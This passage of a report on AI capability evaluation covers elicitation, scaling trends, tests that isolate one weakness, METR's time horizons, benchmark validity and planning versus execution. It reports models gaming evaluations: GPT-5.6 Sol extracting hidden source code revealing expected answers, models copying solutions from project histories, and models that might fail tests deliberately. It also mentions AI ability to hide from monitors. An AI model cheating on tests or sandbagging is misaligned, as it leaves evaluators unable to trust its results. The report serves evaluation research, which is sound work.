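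Fine-tuning also depended on good demonstrations. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many answers they used. Failed fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of inability if nobody can demonstrate the skill well, which may be true of skills beyond those of human experts. The locks were also artificial. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, and abilities that training has hidden by accident might be harder still to recover.

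Successful fine-tuning can also be ambiguous, because it might have taught the model a new ability rather than brought out one it already had. The amount of training data helps to distinguish the two, since one demonstration can hardly teach a model mathematics but a hundred thousand might. The distinction matters less for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can run the same training and get the ability either way.

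### What trends across models show

Comparing larger and smaller models of one family shows the effect of size alone, while comparing successive generations shows the combined effect of everything developers changed. If scores rise from one generation to the next, current methods are producing better weights, and the weakness is probably temporary. Scores might still level off before they are high enough for a model to cause a given harm.

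Flat scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a model must complete ten steps to succeed at a task, and over five generations its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Someone who tested only the first two generations would see almost no progress on the task, even though the model was improving steadily at each step.

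Fine-tuning can reveal progress that a flat curve hides. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, modelled performance on a task as

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls as models get better. Performance stays at the chance level B until the loss drops below the threshold E, and then it climbs. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raises E, so weaker models begin to succeed. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far the threshold moved, and used this to estimate where it would be for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. On four standard benchmarks, their predictions came close to the true threshold. In some cases, they could make predictions about models trained with up to four times as much compute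 as the ones they tested. That is a small increase, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5.

It is also possible to predict a hard ability from easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation among models, and the first, a measure of general capability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then fitted the formula

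success on the hard task ≈ σ(β · S + α),

where S holds a model's three capability scores, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β and α come from the data. With the strongest models left out of the fit, the formula still closely predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents. A weakness that follows such a curve should shrink as models improve in general, with no breakthrough aimed at it.

Some abilities track general capability less closely. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that general ability grew strongly with model size, while some abilities specific to one benchmark hardly grew. Recent tests of models that handle both images and text show a similar pattern. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), models of every size tested got the same questions wrong, about a third of the total. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that larger versions of Qwen3.5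 did little better than smaller ones on seven of 13 spatial tasks.

These results are only about size, and a new training method might help where size does not. They can also differ between model families. On a task about volume, scaling added 6.4 points in Qwen3.5 but 26.8 in Gemma4. A trend can even be spurious. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones and traced the failures to how researchers had prompted them.

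In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of training compute on six benchmarks, and how it changed over time. On four of the benchmarks, estimates based on earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the best attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising, so an apparent limit would soon have been out of date.

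### Do language models lack something essential?

Some researchers expect certain weaknesses to last because they think the whole approach is missing something. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that systems trained to predict text lack a model of the world in which they could try out actions before taking them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and need explicit rules for handling symbols. Models' uneven abilities give this view some support. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests that models do best on software tasks that resemble what they trained on, though it calls the idea speculative.

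Others, including most of the experts AISI interviewed, expect larger models and more reinforcement learning to be enough. Many of them cite Richard Sutton's 2019 argument, the "Bitter Lesson". Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) summarises it as the claim that general methods that make better use of computing power are ultimately the most effective. The history of chain of thought supports them. The one-pass limit is about as fundamental as a weakness can be, but developers used chain of thought to get around it without replacing the transformer. That success may not carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check.

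Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a language model. If developers add a search engine, a lasting memory and a way to learn during use, LeCun or Marcus could say that the language model itself still lacks the missing ability, while their opponents could say that the language-model approach worked. Safety depends on what the combined system can do.

### A procedure for deciding

Evaluators can work through these kinds of evidence in order, starting with the explanations that are easiest to test. The steps below draw on METR's procedure and on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for testing by AI companies. For example, suppose an agent loses track of which machines in a network it has already searched, and evaluators want to know how long this will keep it from completing an intrusion.

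1. Remove spurious causes. Read the transcripts, and check whether the scaffold deleted the record of earlier actions. If the agent succeeds once someone has repaired the scaffold, it never had the weakness.
2. Elicit. Give the agent a file for notes, a larger budget and, where a real attacker could retry, several attempts. If this works, the weakness is one that any competent attacker can remove.
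3. Fine-tune the model on good runs of similar tasks. If a few examples are enough, the ability was probably there already. If many good examples make no difference, a training limit becomes more likely.
4. Compare generations. Run the same test on older and smaller models, with and without fine-tuning. If scores are rising in either condition, treat the weakness as temporary. Flat scores in several families of models, even after fine-tuning, are better evidence that it will last.
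5. Look for a theoretical reason. Following a long series of moves is hard to do in one pass, but an agent that writes down each move isn't bound by that limit. A proof protects nobody unless it covers the whole system, including its tools and notes.
6. Set a date for retesting. If the agent can handle tasks that take a person three hours, and the intrusion would take twelve, it needs two doublings. At the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2024, that takes about six months. The next test has to come well before then, and sooner if a new model, training method or scaffold appears.

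## How is a test built that measures one weakness and not the others?

In the last example, the evaluators knew that their agent was losing track of machines, but usually they know only that it failed. Suppose an agent has twelve hours to copy a file from a practice network and fails. It may have chosen a hopeless plan, forgotten a password it found in the second hour, or misread an error message and abandoned a route that was open. A realistic task requires an agent to plan, remember and interpret errors, so evaluators can't tell from the failure alone which of these abilities it lacked.

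Evaluators can use a task that requires little besides the ability being tested, such as repeating back a list of numbers to test memory. But a model may pass and still forget things in real work, or fail and manage there by keeping notes in a file. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by starting with a real task and changing only one thing about it.

### Supplying one part at a time

The most direct method is to supply the ability the agent may lack and see whether it then succeeds. To test planning, evaluators put a correct plan in the agent's instructions. To test memory, they add a program that logs every machine the agent has searched and shows it the log before each action. To test self-correction, they have a person or a second program point out errors as they happen. They keep the model, tasks, tools and budget the same.

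Two weaknesses can hide each other, so evaluators need to try the aids together as well as separately. The success rates in this example are invented and assume 100 runs each.

| Aid supplied | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Correct plan | 25% | 22% |
| Memory aid | 55% | 24% |
| Both | 60% | 80% |

Agent A's limiting weakness is memory. The memory aid adds 35 points with or without the plan, while the plan adds only 5. For agent B, neither aid does much alone, but the two together add 60 points. Someone who tried only one aid at a time would wrongly conclude that neither planning nor memory was holding agent B back. Statisticians measure this joint effect with the interaction:

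interaction = both − plan only − memory only + neither.

It is 60 − 25 − 55 + 20 = 0 points for agent A and 80 − 22 − 24 + 20 = 54 points for agent B.

Some of these differences could be due to luck. With *n* independent runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For agent A's rates of 20% and 25%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, more than the 5-point gap, so the experiment provides no real evidence that the plan helps. The 35-point gain from the memory aid is more than five standard errors, and agent B's interaction is more than six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain, evaluators would need about 1,100 runs per condition.

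The runs may not be independent either. If the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If every attempt at a task ends the same way, the 100 runs contain no more information than ten, and the standard error rises to nearly 19 points when each condition uses different tasks. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces the problem. The UK AI Security Institute warns that conventional analyses overlook this grouping of runs by task and can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. It has developed a statistical method, HiBayES, to account for the grouping.

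Evaluators should expect some interaction even between independent steps, because the chances of success multiply. Suppose an agent plans well enough 40% of the time and remembers enough 50% of the time, so it succeeds 20% of the time. Giving it a plan that raises the 40% to 80% doubles its success rate to 40%. A memory aid that raises the 50% to 100% also doubles it, and both aids together bring it to 80%. That is 20 points more than the sum of the separate gains would predict, although the steps are independent. Ratios are more informative here because the factors for independent steps multiply. Agent B's success rate rises by a factor of 1.1 with the plan and 1.2 with the memory aid, so independent steps would give about 26% with both. The actual figure is 80%, so the aids probably depend on each other. Perhaps agent B forgets the plan unless it also has a log to check it against.

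An aid can also supply more than evaluators intend. A plan for breaking into a network might name the machine with the flawed software, and so supply knowledge too. Extra text can help or distract an agent regardless of its content, and evaluators can check for this by supplying a plan of the same length for a different network. The harness may be an aid as well. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar environments, with one harness and 99.9% with another. Researchers can also supply everything except the ability they want to study. In one study of long tasks, they provided both the plan and the knowledge.

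When an aid is impractical, evaluators can test the side skills separately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, if a reasoning test depends on facts about the world, evaluators should first check whether the model knows those facts, then adjust the score. If a test requires answers in a strict format, they should separately test whether the model can follow that format, and allow retries. About a fifth of the benchmarks the paper reviewed required a structured format.

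### Raising one demand at a time

A difficulty ladder is a series of tasks that require increasing amounts of one ability. To test memory, evaluators could build practice networks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 machines, all equally easy to search, and see at what size the agent starts to lose track. This shows both whether the weakness exists and how severe it is. If agents could handle 8 machines last year and can handle 16 this year, evaluators can estimate when they will be able to handle as many as a real target has.

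A longer task gives an agent more chances to make any kind of mistake. An agent with perfect memory that slips on 2% of machines will get through 32 without a slip only 52% of the time. To separate this effect from forgetting, evaluators can build a second ladder that is identical except that the agent always sees which machines it has already searched. The gap between scores on the two ladders shows how much of the decline is due to memory.

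In its earlier guidance for test designers, METR recommended families of tasks that vary in difficulty. It suggested starting with hard tasks and making easier versions by giving the agent advice or part of the solution. It also wanted the tasks to have varied bottlenecks, because if every task depended on browsing the web, for instance, a small improvement in browsing could make scores jump suddenly. That variety is sensible for a test of general ability, which was METR's aim. A test of one weakness should instead use tasks that all depend on the same ability, so that scores jump when the weakness disappears.

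METR's time horizon, which it was still publishing in 2026, is based on tasks ordered by how long they take a skilled person. It measures the length of task an agent can complete, but longer tasks usually require more planning, memory and error correction all at once, so evaluators need other tests to find out why the agent fails.

### Scoring partial progress

If an agent almost never completes a task, aids and ladders may leave evaluators with only failures to compare. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to get more information from such tasks. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a critique from the same year by researchers in the MATS training programme, describes and tests both methods.

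The first method divides a task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. Evaluators start some runs at each milestone, with the earlier work done, and then multiply the success rates. Anterola and colleagues do this for the phases of a cyberattack.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching each, so it completes the task one time in 400. A hundred full runs would probably contain no successes, and only about five would get far enough to attempt the second milestone. If evaluators instead test the agent on each milestone separately, 100 times each, the variance of their estimate of the completion rate is about 9.5 times lower, for roughly the same amount of compute. They also learn which stage is weak.

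The MATS researchers tried this on ten small tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The estimates were mostly accurate when a run counted as a success only if the agent reached every milestone in order. When any run with the right final answer counted, the method underestimated the agents' success rates, and the true rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. In one task, where the agent had to solve puzzles to move through a series of folders, the estimate was 39% and the true rate was 79%. Agents often skipped a milestone, took the milestones in another order or found a route nobody had foreseen, such as solving a problem about running speed in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour.

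The estimate also depends on where the second stage starts. On the hardest task, the true success rate was 1%. Starting from the agent's own first-stage work, which was poor, gave an estimate of 0.1%, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. Supplying a correct plan or any other aid could also skew a test's result, because the agent may continue from a person's good work in ways it never would from its own.

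The second method measures how much help the agent needs. At each step the model proposes several actions, which software sorts by how likely the model was to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that makes progress. If this is number *i* on the list, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The first action on the list costs 1 bit and the third costs about 3.6. Adding up the bits and converting them to a probability gives

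P(task) ≈ the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps.

The flaw is that every step counts as at least 1 bit, however easy it is, so eight trivial steps bring the estimated chance of success down to 0.4%. That was the estimate for the MATS researchers' easiest task, repeatedly doubling a number, but the agent succeeded 96% of the time. They suggested instead measuring the share of proposed actions that make progress at each step and multiplying those shares. This estimated 98% on the doubling task but only 24% on another where the true rate was 58%. It also assumes that an agent never recovers from a bad action, which makes it less suitable for models that correct themselves.

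The researchers concluded that nobody should use any of these estimates for critical decisions, except the plain success rate on whole tasks. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, since they make a model look safer than it is. But for finding a weakness, the overall estimate matters less than where the trouble occurs. If the expert accepts the first action at nine steps but has to go down to the eighth action at the tenth step, the tenth step deserves a closer look even if the overall estimate is badly wrong.

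As agents complete more tasks, evaluators need such estimates less. METR bases its time horizons on success at whole tasks, and in February 2026 AISI described analysing transcripts of runs to look for the causes of failure.

### Inferring abilities from patterns of scores

With scores from many models on many tests, researchers can look for separate abilities without running any new experiments. If two tests rely on the same ability, the models that do well on one should do well on the other. Factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human test scores, expresses this as

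x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error. Researchers know only the scores and estimate the rest. Scores on a good memory test should correlate strongly with scores on other memory tests and less strongly with scores on planning tests. If they correlate equally with scores on every other test, the test probably measures general ability.

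In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. However, 29 models is a small sample, and the three factors fit the data poorly. One standard measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The models also date from 2020 to January 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model and capable agents.

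Ilić and Gignac (2024) got less encouraging results from a larger study of 591 models, which Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They tried to separate abilities like those in human intelligence tests but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The data did fit a single general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, plus one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Critics can reasonably object that the abilities are too correlated to separate, and that a supposed test of memory or planning is just another test of how good the model is overall.

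But abilities can rise together even if they are distinct. Children's height and vocabulary, for example, are correlated because both increase with age. In language models, size plays a similar role. Kearns argues that the general factor partly reflects size, and builds a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. The statistical model removes the dominant factor and predicts scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

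There is also direct evidence that abilities can vary separately. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If both depended on a single ability, these models would not be better at one and worse at the other, though the companies that trained their models this way may have differed in other respects too.

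The objection weakens conclusions drawn only from comparisons between models. If every model with a poor memory also plans badly, we can't tell from their scores which weakness made them fail. The objection applies much less to supplying one part at a time, because that experiment changes one thing within a single model. Agent A's memory can be its limiting weakness even if memory and planning are perfectly correlated across all other models.

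### Rating what each task demands

Another drawback of factor analysis is that the factors depend on which models researchers include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; a version appeared in Nature in April 2026) by choosing the abilities in advance. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for rating how much a question requires things like logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds or knowledge of natural science. They then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people, with an average correlation of 0.86.

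Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low. To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand more of it than of any other ability, plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. This method builds a difficulty ladder from existing questions, and a model's score doesn't change when new models are added to the comparison.

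Zhou and colleagues tested their ratings by training a simple program to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions to predict | AUROC |
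|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore capture something that carries over to unfamiliar tests. But the drop on new benchmarks was greatest for reasoning models, which matter most for current risks. The battery also contains few tasks for agents, so there is little evidence on whether the ratings would predict an agent's success at a long intrusion.

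The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires besides the one it is named for. One set of civil service exam questions was supposed to measure logical reasoning but also made considerable demands on most other abilities. Very few of the questions required only one ability. If a question makes high demands on both memory and planning, the ratings can't show which one caused a failure. An evaluator could use the ratings to identify likely causes, then supply each missing ability to confirm which one was responsible.

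Two of the 18 scales measure sources of difficulty that aren't abilities. One, called volume, rises with the time a competent person would need to answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but requires no better arithmetic. On this view, a test of a particular ability should control for task length, which METR uses to measure agents.

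### Checking that the test measures what it claims

All these designs depend on sound tasks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 61% of the benchmarks measured a combination of abilities, which Bean and colleagues say researchers should test separately. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

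The reviewers often had to make judgment calls, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general finding is hard to dismiss. An evaluator can't assume that an existing benchmark called "planning" measures planning.

A model can fail even a realistic test because the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that experts had already screened for errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to reports on the audit by Epoch AI and The Decoder, a technology news site, at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

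These faults distort the search for weaknesses more as models improve. If a model always fails the 16% of problems with flawed tests and scores 50% overall, those problems make up about a third of its failures. If it scores 80%, they make up about four fifths. Someone who studied the stronger model's failures to find its limiting weakness would mostly find flaws in the tests.

OpenAI had encouraged researchers to switch to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its recommendation after auditing the test and finding about 30% of the tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some required the solver to guess the exact names the original programmers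 had chosen. Both figures are high enough to matter, though the gap between them suggests that auditors disagree on what counts as broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 70%. The best models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or the models had seen the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. So the same benchmark can understate one ability and overstate another.

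Evaluators can catch many of these problems by having qualified people attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the model. If those people also fail, the task is probably at fault. Evaluators can also read the successful runs as carefully as the failures, to check that the model used the ability being tested. Even a valid task won't reveal what a model can do if the model fails deliberately.

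### Do such tests tell developers what to fix?

People can also use a test that isolates a weakness to decide what to work on. If researchers published the result for agent A, developers would learn that better planning is hardly worth their time and that a memory aid nearly triples the success rate. The aid may itself be an improvement they can copy.

Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR emerged, defended openness in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that better public understanding of what models and agents can do reduces risk overall, even if it attracts more investment. Governments and companies can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. He also thought agents built from language models were a comparatively safe kind of AI, because people can read the steps they write out. He expected the easy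 improvements to come eventually, and thought making them earlier would leave fewer to arrive in a rush later.

Part of this argument depended on how little work had gone into agents in 2023. By 2026 they were a main focus of the leading companies, so there is less reason to hope that early progress will prevent a later rush. Developers also have transcripts of their own models' failures and strong commercial reasons to study them, so a published test may tell them little new, which makes publishing it less harmful. This applies least to obscure weaknesses that matter for an attack but hardly at all for a product, such as a poor ability to hide from monitors. Developers have little commercial reason to look for those, so a published diagnosis could alert them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed.

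Another reply is to keep the tasks private. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to hold back a representative private test set and compare scores on it with scores on the public one. This stops developers from training on the answers, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that a model has seen the public tasks. But developers can still train against the weakness itself. Once a paper reports that agents fail because they lose track of what they have done, developers can write their own memory tasks to train on. Developers can also have access to the private tasks. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, when it reported o3's score of 25%.

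Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. An outsider could audit all of SWE-Bench Pro only because its tasks were available. If a government relied on a private test with a similar share of broken tasks, a dangerous model might appear to have a weakness it had already overcome, and few people could notice. One compromise is to let independent auditors inspect the private tasks, and to publish how often models fail but not the aids that made them succeed. This would still reveal which weakness evaluators consider important, but developers would have to find the remedy themselves.

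## Why do models fail at long tasks: planning, memory or execution?

Difficulty with long tasks is one of the most closely measured candidate weaknesses, but "long-horizon ability" covers at least three abilities. An agent has to plan a sequence of steps. It has to keep track of the state of the task, which grows as the work goes on. It also has to keep executing steps it already knows how to do correctly, even after hundreds or thousands of them.

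The aids described earlier, a ready-made plan and a log of past actions, can make up for bad planning or poor tracking. Neither would prevent an execution error, such as typing the wrong address after 300 correct commands.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known measure of long-task ability is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

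1. Collect tasks that software can score. Most involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.
2. Time skilled professionals on the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
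3. Run the agent on each task several times and mark each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. For example, an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

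The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also hides large differences in success rates between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

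| Model | 50% time horizon | Date of METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |

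The January figures are slightly too high for the stronger models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Where the measurements stop working

METR's time-horizon estimates have become less certain as models have begun to complete its longest tasks. When METR (2026) released its current set of 228 tasks, it expected 31 of them to take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

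Near this ceiling, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks.

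Cheating makes even more difference. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
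| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. As of mid-August 2026, the latest addition to METR's public list was still Mythos Preview, from May.

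### Why the horizon doesn't identify the weakness

Longer tasks usually require more of several abilities at once, so even a precise time horizon would not show which one an agent lacks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's method as a form of item response theory, a statistical technique that places test-takers and questions on a common scale. The method summarises an agent's skill at software engineering as a single number.

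Comparisons between fields suggest that task length alone doesn't explain why agents fail. In a note on the limits of time horizons as a measure, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. When an agent can complete a five-hour programming task but fails a five-minute task on a screen, the cause is not a lack of memory or persistence.

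The measure also leaves out repetition. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A model that starts making mistakes after hundreds of identical steps could therefore still have a long time horizon.

To find out why agents failed, Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs and sorted them by cause.

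| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Planning accounted for less than a fifth of the failures in both GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 often repeated an action that had just failed, and o1 rarely did. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early, which doesn't clearly belong to planning, memory or execution. But o1's failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's, the samples are small, and both models are old.

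### Can models plan?

The most prominent sceptic about planning is the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. In 2024, he and his colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can propose plans for other software to check. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes problems about stacking blocks, in which a model must write a complete list of moves from a starting arrangement to a goal. A disguised version replaces the names of the moves with unrelated words but keeps the logic the same, so the change shouldn't affect a model that works out the consequences of each move.

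It did affect OpenAI's o1-preview. In 2024 the group found that this early reasoning model solved about 98% of the plain problems but only 53% of the disguised ones. It also solved only about 24% of plain problems that needed at least 20 moves. The drop on disguised problems is good evidence of a weakness in planning, but the drop on longer problems could also have come from mistakes in carrying out a good plan.

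The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, involves the same ambiguity. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks require 1,023. The models solved small towers, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell sharply to almost zero. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had basic limits.

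In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen blamed the tests for part of the collapse. The researchers had asked models to list every move, which could require a longer answer than a model was able to give. They had also marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

The objection about the river crossings is decisive for those puzzles, since nobody can solve them. The objection about length explains less, because the solution for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, which the models could write. But another of Apple's results suggests that planning wasn't the main problem. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) blame execution in *The Illusion of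 Diminishing Returns*, pointing out that the models had followed the right plan for many moves before they made a mistake.

In real work, planning usually means choosing between approaches before their results are known. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests this with questions about forks, the points in a long task where an agent must pick one way forward. Models did worse when a choice took longer to play out. Allowing more reasoning made almost no difference. Between the lowest and highest settings, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest at the forks where they did worst, so they seem to have recognised the hard choices without being able to predict how they would turn out. Being unable to predict the results of a choice is a different planning weakness from being unable to work out a thousand moves of a puzzle.

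### Execution when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. For the plan, they named a word on each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the correct totals after those two turns are 12 and −28.

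The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which answered directly, without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues checked each turn against the model's own previous total, so one early error wouldn't by itself make the later turns count as wrong. The longer text might have made the task harder, or the models' earlier mistakes might have led to more mistakes.

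To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length had some effect. The largest models tested, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But as the share of errors in the history rose, every model without reasoning, even the largest, made more mistakes.

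Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. If a text is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Telling the models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

Reasoning mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect accuracy.

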